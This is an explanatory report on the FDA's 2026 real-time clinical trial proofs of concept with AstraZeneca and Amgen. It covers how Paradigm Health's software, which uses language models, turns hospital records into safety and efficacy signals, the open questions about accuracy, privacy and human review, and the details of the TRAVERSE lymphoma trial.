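# The FDA's real-time clinical trials with AstraZeneca and Amgen, and its AI tool Elsa

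## How trial data normally reach the FDA, and what was announced in April 2026

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new medicine may be sold in the United States. Most of the evidence for that decision comes from clinical trials, which drug companies run at hospitals and clinics. The companies ordinarily submit the results after a trial ends. On 28 April 2026 the FDA announced that two cancer trials, one by AstraZeneca and one by Amgen, would report selected findings to the agency while they were still running. The FDA calls this a real-time clinical trial (RTCT). Marty Makary, FDA commissioner at the time, told reporters that reviewers "can see safety signals and clinical endpoints in the cloud" in real time, according to BioSpace's *Amgen, AstraZeneca join FDA effort harnessing cloud for real-time clinical trials*. An endpoint is the outcome a trial measures to judge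 a treatment, such as whether a tumour shrinks. A signal is a safety event or efficacy result that meets criteria the FDA and the company agreed on beforehand.

FDA staff have also used a generative AI assistant, Elsa, since June 2025. Government Executive's *FDA to pilot real-time clinical drug trials through cloud and AI* (2026) describes it as a tool for reading, writing and summarising reports. Elsa is separate from the system that transmits signals from the two trials.

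### The phases of testing and who does what

Before a company gives an experimental drug to people in the United States, it files an investigational new drug application (IND) with the FDA. The application contains the laboratory and animal results and the protocol, the written plan for the trial. Testing in people then usually goes through three phases. Phase 1 looks for side effects and a tolerable dose, typically in a few dozen participants. For many drugs, the participants are healthy volunteers, but cancer trials mostly enrol patients because the drugs are often too toxic for healthy people. Phase 2 gives the drug to up to several hundred people with the disease to see whether it shows signs of working. Phase 3 commonly compares the drug with the standard treatment or a placebo in several hundred to several thousand patients, and normally supplies the main evidence for approval.

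Letters mark stages within a phase. A Phase 1b trial, for example, generally follows the first dose-finding work and tests the drug in a more closely defined group of patients. "Early-phase" covers Phase 1 and early Phase 2. When the company thinks it has enough evidence, it submits a marketing application, which, according to Makary, can run to millions of pages.

A trial's sponsor is the company or institution legally responsible for it. The sponsor writes the protocol, supplies the drug and answers to the FDA. Hospitals and clinics, called sites, treat the participants. At each site, a physician called the investigator leads the work, and research coordinators do much of the daily recording. Many sponsors hire a contract research organisation (CRO) to do part of their job, such as inspecting records at the sites, managing the database or running the statistics.

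Some trials also have a data monitoring committee (DMC), a group of independent experts who review the results as they accumulate. In a blinded trial, patients and the sponsor don't know who is receiving which treatment, but the committee can see the results by treatment group. It can advise the sponsor to change or stop the trial. DMCs are standard in large Phase 3 trials and less common in small early ones, where the sponsor and investigators often review safety themselves. The FDA reviews the protocol at the start, can halt a trial it considers unsafe, and judges the results at the end.

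### One data point on the conventional route

Suppose a patient in a lymphoma trial develops a fever. A nurse takes the patient's temperature and enters it in the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's computer record of the patient's care. For the trial, this first entry is the source, the version people will check every later copy against.

Some time later, a research coordinator opens the record, finds the fever and types it into the electronic data capture system, a separate database that the sponsor maintains for the trial. The coordinator also enters when the fever began, how severe it was and whether the investigator thinks the drug caused it. This copying, called abstraction, is largely manual. Jennifer Litton, chief clinical research officer at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, began as a study coordinator. In the FDA's podcast *The Power of Real-Time Clinical Trials*,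 recorded on the day of the announcement, she recalled copying paper records into a laptop, from which the data "went to three other places", and said the work had changed little since.

Software then flags impossible values, such as a fever that ends before it starts. A monitor working for the sponsor or the CRO compares the coordinator's entry with the hospital record, a step called source data verification, and checks whether the record as a whole is complete and makes sense. If the dates differ, the monitor sends the site a query and the coordinator answers it. Once staff have resolved the queries, the sponsor locks the database so that nobody can alter it. Statisticians count the fevers, compare them across doses or treatment groups and write up the results, which the sponsor submits to the FDA. By then the fever is one entry in a table and may have occurred months or years earlier.

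Emma Meagher, who oversees clinical research at the University of Pennsylvania's medical school, described a shorter version of the same sequence to Schell in *3 Views From Inside FDA's RTCT Pilot*. She said data are abstracted from the source, transferred to the data capture system, submitted to the sponsor, and aggregated before they reach the FDA. Under the new arrangement, she said, data can be transmitted as soon as someone enters them in the source record.

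Makary called the routine of manual entry and repeated packaging "tedious", as Eglovitch (2026) reported in *FDA announces efforts to advance real-time clinical trials*, and the people who do the copying seem to agree. But part of the old delay comes from finding mistakes. Tobolowsky and Valentine (2026), lawyers who advise drug developers, report in *FDA Announces New Real-Time Clinical Trial Initiative to Expedite Development* that raw data were misleading in many cases. Sometimes staff had recorded something wrongly. In other cases, the first record missed something else that had happened to the patient and affected the outcome. For instance, influenza might turn out to have caused the fever in the example.

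The stage at which the FDA sees the data therefore matters. According to *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* (Al-Faruque, 2026), the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), a trade group, later asked the agency whether "real-time" access meant raw hospital records, uncleaned entries in the data capture system, or data that a sponsor had released after verification and queries.

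Some safety data already reach the FDA during a conventional trial. US rules require sponsors to report a serious and unexpected reaction within 15 calendar days if they suspect the drug caused it, and within seven days if it was fatal or life-threatening. BMJ Group's *US pushes real time clinical trials to eliminate “dead time” in approvals* therefore simplifies when it says that in standard trials data go to the agency "only after each phase ends". Tumour measurements, milder or expected side effects, and the analysis needed to interpret them usually do wait until then.

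### The announcement of 28 April 2026

Makary and Jeremy Walsh, then the FDA's chief AI officer, presented the initiative at the agency's headquarters in Maryland. Both have since left the FDA. They announced the start of the proof-of-concept trials and a request for public comment on a larger effort.

AstraZeneca's trial, TRAVERSE, is a Phase 2 study in patients with previously untreated mantle cell lymphoma, a rare blood cancer. Its sites include MD Anderson and the University of Pennsylvania. Amgen's trial, STREAM-SCLC, is a Phase 1b study in limited-stage small cell lung cancer. The FDA said in its press release that it had met with each sponsor to set the criteria for reporting signals. It had already received and validated signals from TRAVERSE through Paradigm Health, a company whose software looks for them in hospital records. The agency concluded from this only that the technical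 framework for sharing signals was feasible.

The request for information, *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program* (2026), appeared the next day in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. In it, the FDA described a "proposed pilot program" on how AI could speed up early-phase trials and improve their decisions, and asked how it should choose participants and measure success. According to the press release, the selection criteria were due in July and the choice of trials in August.

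Makary's main argument was about delay. A new drug takes 10 to 12 years to reach the market, and by Makary's account 45% of the time between the start of Phase 1 and the marketing application is "dead time", in which no trial is running and staff are doing paperwork. On the podcast, Makary called the figure a statistic "we saw" and did not name the study behind it. Walsh spoke of cutting total trial time by as much as 20 to 40%. Half a year later, Schell wrote in *Washington's Clinical Trial Alphabet Soup* that any meaningful shortening "remains to be demonstrated".

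The dead time arises partly because each phase is usually a separate study. After Phase 1 ends, the sponsor must analyse it, write a new protocol, sign new contracts with hospitals and prepare them to enrol before the first patient can enter Phase 2. Litton described what this delay means for an oncologist who has seen a drug work in Phase 1 and has patients with no other options. The FDA's long-term aim is what it calls continuous trials. The agency reasons that if reviewers already know the important results when the last Phase 1 patient finishes treatment, the pause before the next phase could shrink or disappear. On the podcast, Litton imagined a single study covering a drug's whole development, with points at which the sponsor and regulator decide whether to continue.

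Walsh's further reason was that the FDA asks for too much data. The agency receives a lot of material that "we don't even look at", Walsh told reporters in a briefing quoted in ABC News' *FDA set to pilot test real-time tracking of clinical trials* (2026). Agreeing on signals in advance forces reviewers to decide, before the data arrive, what they need for a decision. The podcast discussion described the principle as "minimum necessary", with the option of adding fields later if reviewers found they missed them. This is a more radical idea than faster delivery, because a regulator could receive the usual material sooner without asking whether it needs less of it.

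Agency leaders also presented the initiative as a way to keep US biomedical research competitive with countries such as China, according to Axios' *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time*. In a CNBC interview summarised by Asianet Newsable, Makary had blamed several bottlenecks for an American lag in starting trials. According to CNBC's own figures, China now runs more clinical trials than the United States and accounts for nearly a third of new drug approvals worldwide. The concern continued after Makary left. In October 2026, *HHS kicks off new programs to speed clinical trials* (Jensen, 2026), whose headline also mentioned Chinese competition, reported that the FDA's parent department was considering ending the phased system altogether. Makary also mentioned future pandemics, and one of the hospital guests on the podcast recalled tracking Covid patients across a health system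 with spreadsheets and twice-daily calls.

Walsh said the goal was a faster decision "without compromising any safety". As a further assurance, Makary said the agency would at first take both the routine submissions and the real-time signals, and reassess at the end of the pilot, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA unveils plan for real-time review of clinical trial data*. Because the routine submissions continue in full, sites and sponsors have extra work for now.

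### Where press accounts went wrong

The FDA had announced the "initiation" of the two trials, but some coverage made the project sound further along than it was. HealthDay (2026) reported that the FDA had "completed the first tests" of the system and that both companies were already sharing live signals. The FDA had received signals only from AstraZeneca's trial, and Amgen was still choosing its sites. Neither trial had produced a result about its drug, and the agency did not report making any regulatory decision based on the signals.

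The word "pilot" also caused confusion. Fierce Biotech wrote of two companies "already taking part in a pilot program", and Schell and others have used the word for the whole initiative. Officials encouraged this by using the word loosely themselves. In the FDA's own scheme, AstraZeneca's and Amgen's trials are proofs of concept, and the wider pilot was only a proposal in April, with no participants. The proofs of concept and the pilot may also have different subjects. The press release described the pilot as "for RTCT", but the Federal Register notice is about AI in early-phase trials, including its use to recruit patients and choose doses, and does not mention real-time reporting to the agency. BIO told the FDA that it could not tell which of these was the main objective.

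Walsh told reporters that the FDA was not interested in patient-level data "right now". Makary's description of a "direct data feed", with regulators learning of a fever as the patient has it, could suggest instead that FDA staff would watch each patient's chart live. In an example on the FDA's podcast, a hospital could stream a patient's blood pressure from a device at home and analyse every reading, but send the FDA only a notice that the pressure had met the agreed criterion.

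It was less clear whether such a notice concerns one patient or many. Kiran Mazumdar-Shaw, who chairs the Indian drugmaker Biocon, took the plan to mean aggregated figures such as rates of side effects. Her comment appeared in a collection of praise for the initiative published by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). In the same collection, Paradigm's chief executive, Kent Thoelke, said the company identifies when a signal happens "to a patient" in the health record and sends it to the sponsor and the agency. Thoelke's account fits Makary's examples of a single fever and a single shrinking tumour, and his company sends the signals. If he is right, the FDA can learn of events in individual patients without receiving their records, and what it learns depends largely on how the software decides that an event has occurred.

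## The path from hospital record to regulator

In both proof-of-concept trials, Paradigm Health's Study Conduct platform connects the hospital record to the FDA. According to Paradigm Health (2026), the platform captures data from electronic health records and other sources, evaluates them "algorithmically" against reporting criteria, and sends only the critical signals and data to the sponsor and the FDA. The company designed this process for its collaboration with the agency and has published few technical details about it. It has published more about eSource Casebook, a Study Conduct product that moves patient data from the hospital record into a trial's database. Casebook is the best available guide to the early steps, though neither Paradigm nor the FDA has confirmed that the feed to the agency uses all of Casebook.

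### From the record to a signal

Paradigm first connects to hospitals' record systems, which come from different manufacturers and store the same facts in different ways. It connects through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a shared format in which a record system can supply a temperature, a laboratory result or a prescription as a labelled item. With a companion standard, SMART on FHIR, hospital staff can open Paradigm's application from inside the patient's record, according to Paradigm Health's *Capture Cleaner, Higher-Quality Trial Data With Integrated eSource*. Paradigm Health also lists HL7, a family of message formats that hospital systems have long used to exchange data.

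None of this needs AI. Paradigm's software requests certain fields, and the hospital's system returns what has been recorded in them, or nothing if they are empty. If a nurse has recorded a temperature of 102°F for the lymphoma patient in the earlier example, the software receives that number with its unit, the time and the patient's identifier.

Each hospital needs its own connection, and its staff have to learn the system. Emma Meagher of the University of Pennsylvania told Schell it was "still too early to say" how much work the arrangement would save, because sponsors and sites need time to set it up and learn to use it. In *FDA's Real-Time Clinical Trials Initiative Takes Shape*, Amy Abernethy, a former principal deputy commissioner of the FDA, told Potter (2026) that wider use would require common standards so that clinical information moves reliably between hospitals, sponsors and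 regulators.

The second step turns the record into trial data. For structured fields, which hold a number or a choice from a list, the software again follows rules. It converts 102°F to 38.9°C if the trial uses Celsius, matches the hospital's name for a test to the trial's name, and fills in the matching field of the trial's electronic form. Paradigm can reuse these mappings across studies and sites, which saves work, but a mistake in one would recur wherever the company reused it.

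Much of the information a trial needs is in free text, such as doctors' notes, radiology reports and letters from other hospitals. Cleveland Clinic says around 80% of health record data is unstructured. Paradigm processes this text with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. According to Paradigm Health's *Streamline Data Entry And Boost Clinical Trial Efficiency*, the models "extract, structure, and validate" the information a trial requires. For the patient with the fever, a doctor might note that it began the previous evening and that the patient's partner has influenza. From this the models would produce a start date and a possible cause other than the drug, with a link to the supporting passage. Paradigm has not published which models it uses, what instructions it gives them or what it means by "validate".

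Flatiron Health and the drugmaker Sanofi examined five oncology trials in various phases and diseases to see which data could move from the hospital record to the trial database without retyping. They judged that 86% of the data points could be transferred this way. Software could retrieve 43% through FHIR. Another 14% depended on "intentional data capture", in which staff record an item in a set format because the trial needs it, and 28% required a person to extract them from the chart with the help of technology. These results suggest that FHIR, the simplest, rule-based route, covers less than half of a typical trial's data. They are relevant to Paradigm, which has since acquired Flatiron's clinical research business. The percentages don't measure whether the copied data are correct.

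Efficacy signals are likely to depend more on language models than many safety signals do. Temperatures, blood counts and hospital admissions usually have their own fields in the hospital record, but a change in tumour size is more often in the text of a radiologist's report.

In the third step, the software compares the extracted data with the agreed criteria to determine whether to report a signal. A fixed rule can often do this without a language model. For example, cancer researchers commonly define febrile neutropenia, a dangerous combination of fever and few infection-fighting white cells, as a neutrophil count below 1,000 per cubic millimetre with a single temperature above 38.3°C. A patient with a temperature of 38.9°C and a count of 600 meets this definition.

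Tumour response is harder to determine, even when the final calculation is simple. Under the usual standard for solid tumours, a partial response requires the combined diameter of selected tumours to shrink by at least 30%. The software can calculate the change, but only if someone has measured the same tumours as before and the right measurements are extracted from the report. For lymphoma, doctors also use a five-point scale to rate how strongly the tumour shows up on a PET scan, and a radiologist may give the score as a number or describe it in words.

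These are standard definitions, but the two trials may use others. Soon after the announcement, Chew, a lawyer, and Hauke, a regulatory consultant, wrote in *5 Critical Risks With The FDA's Real-Time Trial Monitoring* (2026) that the criteria for real-time reporting "are not yet public". Accounts of who wrote the criteria differ slightly. Paradigm calls them "FDA-defined", while the FDA said it had met with each sponsor to establish them. Neither Paradigm nor the FDA has disclosed whether the comparison uses fixed rules throughout or leaves some judgements to a model.

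The fourth step should be a human check. In Casebook, a research coordinator sees the model's proposed entry beside the highlighted passage in the record, then accepts or corrects it before sending it to the sponsor's database. Paradigm also supplies its own staff for what it calls "human validation", although most of its examples concern finding patients for trials and keeping track of them. The largest gap in the public description is that neither Paradigm nor the FDA has disclosed whether a person must approve each signal before it goes to the agency. Requiring a coordinator's approval would limit the feed to the speed at which the coordinator works. Without that approval, a model's misreading could reach the FDA before anyone at the hospital notices it.

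The FDA did not explain how it validated the first signals from AstraZeneca's trial. It may have compared them with the patients' records, or it may only have checked that the messages arrived intact and in the right format, which would be enough to support its conclusion about feasibility.

### What the sponsor and the FDA receive

The platform sends signals to the sponsor and the FDA at the same time, according to Clinical Research News' *FDA Piloting Real-Time Review of Clinical Trial Data From AstraZeneca, Amgen* (2026). Conventionally, the sponsor receives the data first and has time to question them. With the platform, the sponsor may learn of a suspicious result only when the FDA does, which makes it harder to decide who should respond.

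Accounts differ on when the feed began. Kent Thoelke, Paradigm's chief executive, told Caffrey (2026), in *Ochsner Health, Paradigm Health Partnership Expands Clinical Trial Access*, that the company had been running real-time trials with AstraZeneca and Amgen since December. Jeremy Walsh of the FDA said in April that the process had gone live "this month", according to Awesome Capital's *FDA Says First 'Real-Time' Clinical Trial Is Underway* (2026), a repost of a MedPage Today article. Paradigm's announcement dates the work on reporting protocols to early 2026. Thoelke was probably counting the preparation. Thoelke also said the signals covered eligibility as well as safety, which would presumably let the FDA learn whether enrolled patients met the trial's entry requirements.

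FDA reviewers see the signals in a cloud display, which Makary says covers fevers, hospital admissions and new tumour measurements. The FDA has not published an image of the display or a list of the fields in each message. Outside companies apparently lacked a technical description too. Medable, which sells competing trial software, wrote after an FDA information session on 15 May that it could connect once the agency made its specifications available.

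The FDA planned to use AI at its end too, to help identify signals that could lead to a study being fast-tracked or scrapped, Walsh said in remarks reported by Healthcare Brew's *Experts are cautiously excited about 'real-time' FDA clinical trials*. Medable quoted the agency as saying at the May session that "human beings make decisions at the FDA." The two statements are compatible if software sorts the signals and reviewers decide what to do about them, though reviewers could then act only on the signals the software brings up.

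Healio's *Real-time clinical trials may 'fundamentally transform' research landscape* (2026) said FDA reviewers had access to "EHR data in the cloud". But according to Clinical Research News, Walsh told Reuters that the agency was not seeking raw patient records. Potter likewise says sponsors share agreed data elements without opening their complete databases. Thoelke went further, telling Schell that the FDA receives predefined information about signals and no patient-level data.

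A signal can concern a single patient, so that assurance holds only if "patient-level data" means the patient's chart or full set of trial measurements. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Plans to Speed Up Drug Trials With Real-Time Data, AI* (2026) reports a weaker assurance, that the agency won't collect "all patient-level data", which would still allow it to collect some.

According to Walsh, so little is sent more because the FDA already has a surplus of data than because of privacy. Walsh recalled that people at the first meeting with sponsors took a couple of minutes to understand that the agency did not want to see everything.

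Paradigm also says the feed protects patient privacy and limits the transfer of unnecessary data. A short message exposes less than a copied chart if someone intercepts it or sends it to the wrong place. But the routine submissions continue, which limits the privacy gain. US marketing applications already include data on individual patients, with code numbers in place of names, and FDA inspectors can examine the hospital records behind them. The agency can therefore expect to receive such data from these two trials eventually. A code number does not guarantee anonymity in a small trial, because someone who knows that a neighbour has a rare lymphoma and went into hospital on a certain date might recognise the case.

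The more important privacy question may be how Paradigm, the company in the middle, handles patient data, since its software has to search through many details it will never send on to find a few reportable events. Chew and Hauke ask which of a platform provider's employees can see trial data, how the provider keeps competing sponsors' data apart, and what happens after a breach. They worry mostly about trade secrets, because a stream of results can reveal a sponsor's dosing strategy or its plans to abandon a drug. But the safeguards they propose, including role-based access limits, audit logs and prompt notice of breaches, would also protect patients. Paradigm describes its transfers as "traceable" and "auditable" but has not published the access rules for this project.

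### How close this is to real time

Thoelke is more cautious than Makary about speed, describing analysis in "near real time", with results reaching sponsors and the FDA "in days, rather than months".

On Meagher's account of the data path, transmission can begin only after someone has made an entry in the source record. If a patient has a fever at home on Saturday night and mentions it to a nurse on Tuesday, the software cannot report it before Tuesday. A shrinking tumour becomes visible at the next scan, and cancer trials usually schedule scans weeks apart. A radiologist then has to read the images and write the report.

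According to Paradigm's marketing material on Clinical Trials Arena, data entry takes place an average of eight days after a patient's visit. A study of the company's platform found a median of 1.7 days for automated transfer of structured data. The two numbers come from different settings, so their difference is only a rough estimate, but a saving of about six days seems plausible.

Six days is a small part of the months that Thoelke mentions. Most of the delay on the conventional route comes later, when monitors check entries, sites answer queries and statisticians analyse the locked database. A real-time signal is fast mainly because it reaches the FDA before these steps. A hospital could therefore automate the copying without sending data to the regulator early. Former agency leaders expected the main benefit to come from the "unglamorous data plumbing" and were less certain about the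 benefit of sending data to the FDA in real time, according to BioCentury's *FDA's real-time clinical trials initiative may have real, but unexpected, benefits* (2026).

Some checking could be restored without slowing signals much. Chew and Hauke propose a verification window of 48 to 72 hours for signals that are not emergencies. With a transfer time of 1.7 days, a typical signal would reach the FDA four or five days after the hospital recorded the event. That is still days instead of months, and for most purposes the agency would probably lose little by waiting.

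### What has been measured about accuracy

Neither Paradigm nor the FDA has published how often the feed misses an event or reports one that did not occur. The closest public evidence is a peer-reviewed study of the technology inside Casebook, which Paradigm Health (2026) summarised in April. Johnson & Johnson sponsored the study, and the research team included Flatiron's clinical research business, which then owned the technology. The study enrolled 82 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, at four US community cancer centres and collected data on their reactions to infusions of the drug daratumumab.

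The researchers gathered more than 4,500 data elements. Over 90% were eligible for automated transfer from the hospital record to the study database, where researchers could review them. The system transferred over 99% of the eligible elements. The sponsor raised queries about fewer than 2% of entries, compared with 5.2% for manually entered data.

This is good evidence that the connection works in clinics outside the large academic hospitals, but weaker evidence that the data are accurate. Sponsors query entries that look wrong or incomplete, so if software copies yesterday's temperature instead of today's, the number may look reasonable and nobody will ask about it. To measure accuracy, researchers would have to compare the database with the original records and count the infusion reactions that the system missed or recorded wrongly. Paradigm's summary does not include such a count. Its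 transfer figures are also for structured data, so they do not measure how well a language model reads a doctor's note.

Paradigm's other published results mostly measure labour. According to Caffrey, Paradigm and Ochsner Health, a hospital system in Louisiana, announced in August 2026 that the platform had cut coordinators' manual work in screening patients for trials by 75%. Screening can tolerate more errors, because a doctor or coordinator examines each candidate before anyone joins a trial.

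The shortage of accuracy data extends beyond one company. *Comparing the Accuracy of Traditional vs. Electronic Health Record Extracted Data*, a conference paper from the University of Texas Health Science Center at San Antonio, reports that consistent evidence on the accuracy of such tools is limited, even as more organisations adopt them.

The two trials could help to fill this gap. Because conventional data collection continues in parallel, the FDA will eventually have a cleaned record to compare with the signals it received. Jennifer Litton of MD Anderson told Healio that the participants would make this sort of comparison: "We'll compare this to what we're doing currently, we'll learn, we'll iterate". To be informative, the comparison would have to include both the events in the final database that never produced a signal and the signals that turned out to be wrong. It would also have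 to use the record as it stood at the time, because a model given the chart a year later would also have late notes and corrections.

### How many alerts would be real

Two numbers describe how well such a system performs. Sensitivity is the share of real events it detects, and specificity is the share of uneventful cases in which it raises no alert. Even when both are high, most alerts can be false, because uneventful cases vastly outnumber real events.

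Suppose the software checks each patient's record once a day, and 1,000 of these checks include 10 real events. With 95% sensitivity, it detects 9.5 of them on average. With 98% specificity, 2% of the other 990 checks produce false alerts, which adds about 20. About a third of the roughly 29 alerts are then real. If specificity rises to 99.8%, the false alerts fall to about two, and 83% of alerts are real. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has published the real ones for Study Conduct.

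| Real events per 1,000 checks | Specificity | Real events detected | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 9.5 | 2.0 | 83% |
| 1 | 98% | 0.95 | 20.0 | 5% |
| 1 | 99.8% | 0.95 | 2.0 | 32% |

The lower half of the table covers a rarer event at the same 95% sensitivity. Even with the better system, about two in three flags are false alarms. This is a problem for safety monitoring because the reactions that most concern a regulator are often rare.

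A human check can do as much as better software. If a coordinator reviews the 29 alerts from the first row, keeps all the real ones and rejects nine out of ten false ones, the FDA receives the same mix of real and false alerts as in the second row. This work is manageable in a small trial. With 100 patients and 30 days of checks, the coordinator would have about 88 alerts to review, of which 59 would be false. How far the FDA can trust a signal therefore depends heavily on whether anyone reviews it before it leaves the hospital.

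The calculation assumes that each check is independent, but doctors often copy text from one day's note into the next. If a model misreads a sentence on Monday, it may misread the copies on Tuesday and Wednesday, turning one mistake into three alerts unless the software recognises the repetition. Missed events are harder to notice than false alerts because there is no alert to question. The system in the example misses one event in twenty, and only another source, such as the investigator's own report, would reveal those events.

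### What can go wrong

Many failures would begin before any AI is involved. Notes may be late, and a scanned letter may sit unread in the record for days. Large cancer centres also treat people who live hours away, and someone who develops a high fever at night will go to the nearest emergency department, whose records may not reach the trial hospital for weeks. On the conventional route, a coordinator asks about care received elsewhere at the next visit. Software that checks only the trial hospital's record finds no note of the fever and can easily treat that as evidence that nothing happened.

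To fill gaps in the health record, Paradigm provides forms for staff to complete. Medable promotes another solution, in which patients report their own symptoms between visits on a phone or similar device. Medable has an obvious interest in the idea, but its point is sound, because a hospital record covers only what hospital staff know and patients spend most of a trial at home.

Software could also flag missing information. In a system that Cleveland Clinic described for matching patients to trials, a language model could label each entry requirement as accepted, rejected, borderline or missing information. An investigator then reviewed all the full, partial and borderline matches. A safety feed could use similar labels so that the reviewer can tell "no fever" from "no temperature recorded". There is no public information on whether Study Conduct makes this distinction in its messages to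 the FDA.

The wording of a record can also cause errors. A doctor may write that a patient should call "if fever develops", that an earlier fever has resolved, or that the team wants to rule out pneumonia. None of these sentences reports a new event, but a keyword search for "fever" or "pneumonia" would match them. Language models handle such sentences much better than keyword searches do. Some questions, however, have no definite answer in the text. If a note mentions both the trial drug and influenza, deciding what caused the patient's fever is a medical judgement that the trial investigator is supposed to make. A radiologist who writes that a tumour is "stable to slightly smaller" may not have decided whether it responded to treatment, but a system that has to return yes or no will still produce an answer.

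The record can also contain errors. Chew and Hauke mention a miscoded laboratory value and an adverse event entered twice, either of which could look like a meaningful safety signal before basic review. Duplicates arise easily because the emergency department, the ward and the oncologist may each describe the same admission, and software has to recognise that the three notes concern one event. In a trial with a few dozen patients, counting one serious reaction twice could noticeably change a drug's apparent risk.

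Finally, the software may change, as when a hospital updates its record system and moves a field. A laboratory may start reporting a test in different units, or Paradigm may replace a language model with a newer one that reads some phrases differently. If reports of a side effect rise the week after an update, reviewers need to know whether the patients' health has changed or only the software. They can check this if the company keeps a dated record of every version and tests each one on the same charts. Paradigm has not published its procedure for the two trials, and how the FDA should validate changing models is a question for the wider pilot.

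### Doubts about data integrity, and the replies

Sarah Moeller, a consultant who prepares companies for regulatory inspections, objected more broadly in a LinkedIn comment that Schell quotes. Moeller argued that the initiative "does not ensure the data has integrity", that trained and authorised staff obtained patients' consent in a language the patients understood, or that anyone has monitored and queried the data. Richard Graham, co-founder of a company that sells real-time trial oversight, has seen "countless mistakes" in nearly 30 years of drug development, including mislabelled and lost biological samples. Graham told Healthcare Brew that without better data collection the FDA may simply get "earlier insight into dirty data".

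At the April press conference, Paul Burton, Amgen's chief medical officer, said "the fundamentals of good science do not change" and listed informed consent, monitoring and FDA review among the things that remain essential. Burton later told Schell that patient safety and data integrity "remain central". Litton was more modest, telling Healio that "it won't be perfect" and that perfection should not stop progress.

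Burton answers part of Moeller's objection. A data feed cannot check whether a patient understood a consent form, but it was never meant to, and the people who normally check this are still responsible for it. Graham's concern is harder to dismiss. A mislabelled blood sample puts a wrong result in the hospital record itself, and even software that worked perfectly would send that result to the FDA sooner. Monitoring may catch the error later, as Burton promises, but the agency will already have seen it. Chew and Hauke want the FDA to clarify whether it could act on a signal before anyone has verified it. They also want every correction to be time-stamped and visible to both the agency and the sponsor.

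Burton says that monitoring will remain "absolutely standard", but Paradigm Health advertises Casebook as a way of streamlining source data verification and "in some cases eliminating" it. The company has a reasonable argument for structured fields such as temperature. Nobody retypes them, so a monitor who compares the two copies will rarely find a difference. The argument is much weaker for free text, because the language model can introduce errors. A monitor who skips those entries would be relying on accuracy that Paradigm has not yet demonstrated publicly.

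## The AstraZeneca and Amgen trials

When the FDA announced the two proof-of-concept trials in April 2026, AstraZeneca's TRAVERSE had been running for more than two years and had long since finished enrolling patients, while Amgen was still choosing hospitals for STREAM-SCLC. Far more information is public about TRAVERSE than about Amgen's trial.

| | TRAVERSE | STREAM-SCLC |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | AstraZeneca | Amgen |
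| Phase | 2 | 1b |
| Disease | Untreated mantle cell lymphoma | Limited-stage small cell lung cancer |
| Drugs | Acalabrutinib, venetoclax, rituximab | Probably tarlatamab |
| Participants | 108 | Not public |
| Design | Open-label, with randomisation after about a year | Not public |
| Primary endpoint | Complete response with no lymphoma detectable in the blood | Not public |
| Sites | 29 in seven countries | Amgen was still choosing them in April 2026 |
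| Start and expected end | December 2023 to July 2028 | Not public |

### TRAVERSE

AstraZeneca is testing a three-drug combination without chemotherapy for mantle cell lymphoma, a cancer of B cells, the white blood cells that produce antibodies. Most newly diagnosed patients receive chemotherapy together with an antibody drug. *Traverse*, a conference abstract on the trial's design (Hawkes, Fletcher and colleagues, 2023), reports that this standard treatment can bring long remissions but is significantly toxic, and that almost all patients eventually relapse.

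Acalabrutinib, AstraZeneca's pill, blocks Bruton's tyrosine kinase, an enzyme that B cells need to grow and survive. Venetoclax blocks BCL2, a protein that protects cancer cells from normal cell death. Rituximab is an antibody that attaches to CD20, a protein on the surface of B cells, so that the immune system can attack the cells. AstraZeneca capitalizes the drugs' initials in the trial's name, TrAVeRse.

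Treatment runs in 28-day cycles, according to AstraZeneca's *A Multicentre, Phase II, Open-label Study to Evaluate the Efficacy of Acalabrutinib*. Patients take acalabrutinib and rituximab from the first cycle and add venetoclax in the second. After 13 cycles, or about a year, a central laboratory tests their blood for minimal residual disease (MRD), the few cancer cells that may survive treatment but not show up on a scan. The test's threshold is one cancer cell in 100,000. The primary endpoint is the share of patients who have both a negative MRD test and a complete response, meaning doctors can find no remaining lymphoma by the usual methods.

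Public descriptions differ on whether the trial is randomised. AstraZeneca's entry lists a single group, while the UK Health Research Authority's *TrAVeRse* includes the word "randomised" in its full title. Each fits part of the trial. Everyone receives the same three drugs for the first year. AstraZeneca then randomly assigns patients who reached the primary endpoint to continue acalabrutinib or stop all treatment and remain under observation. Those who relapse after stopping can take acalabrutinib again. Throughout the trial, patients and doctors know which treatment each patient is receiving.

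The first year cannot show that the three drugs work better than chemotherapy, because nobody in the trial receives it. The randomised part tests whether patients who respond very well can safely stop treatment.

AstraZeneca enrolled the first participant on 13 December 2023 and expects the trial to end on 7 July 2028, according to a copy of the registry record on the website Syfrah (2023). Five of the 29 sites are in the United States, and the others are in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom.

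Researchers had collected early results from TRAVERSE by conventional methods before the real-time feed existed. By 31 March 2025, the cancer had shrunk or disappeared in 103 of the 108 patients. Only 12 had completed the assessment at the end of the first year, and all 12 had reached the primary endpoint. Thirty-three patients had suffered a serious adverse event, most often pneumonia, and four had died, three of them because the lymphoma progressed.

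### Tumour lysis and the timing of the feed

Venetoclax can kill so many cancer cells at once that they release potassium, phosphate and uric acid into the blood faster than the kidneys can clear them. This is called tumour lysis syndrome, and it can cause kidney failure, seizures or a fatal heart rhythm, sometimes within a day of the first dose or a dose increase. To reduce the risk, patients in TRAVERSE take the other two drugs for four weeks before starting venetoclax. They begin with 20 mg a day and build up to 400 mg over five weeks, as Hawkes and colleagues describe.

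Tumour lysis is well suited to automatic reporting. Under a widely used definition, a patient has the laboratory form if at least two of four blood values (uric acid, potassium, phosphate and calcium) cross set limits around the start of treatment. Hospitals store all four as numbers, so software can apply the rule without interpreting a doctor's note. A report that takes two days to reach the FDA would be too late to help that patient, who needs fluids and medication within hours, but it could help later patients. If three hospitals each see one case, none may realise that the dose is rising too fast, but someone who receives all three reports might.

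The syndrome has been uncommon with this combination. *Acalabrutinib plus venetoclax and rituximab in treatment-naive mantle cell lymphoma* reports no severe cases among the 21 patients who received the same three drugs in an earlier trial. In TRAVERSE, one moderate case had been recorded by March 2025.

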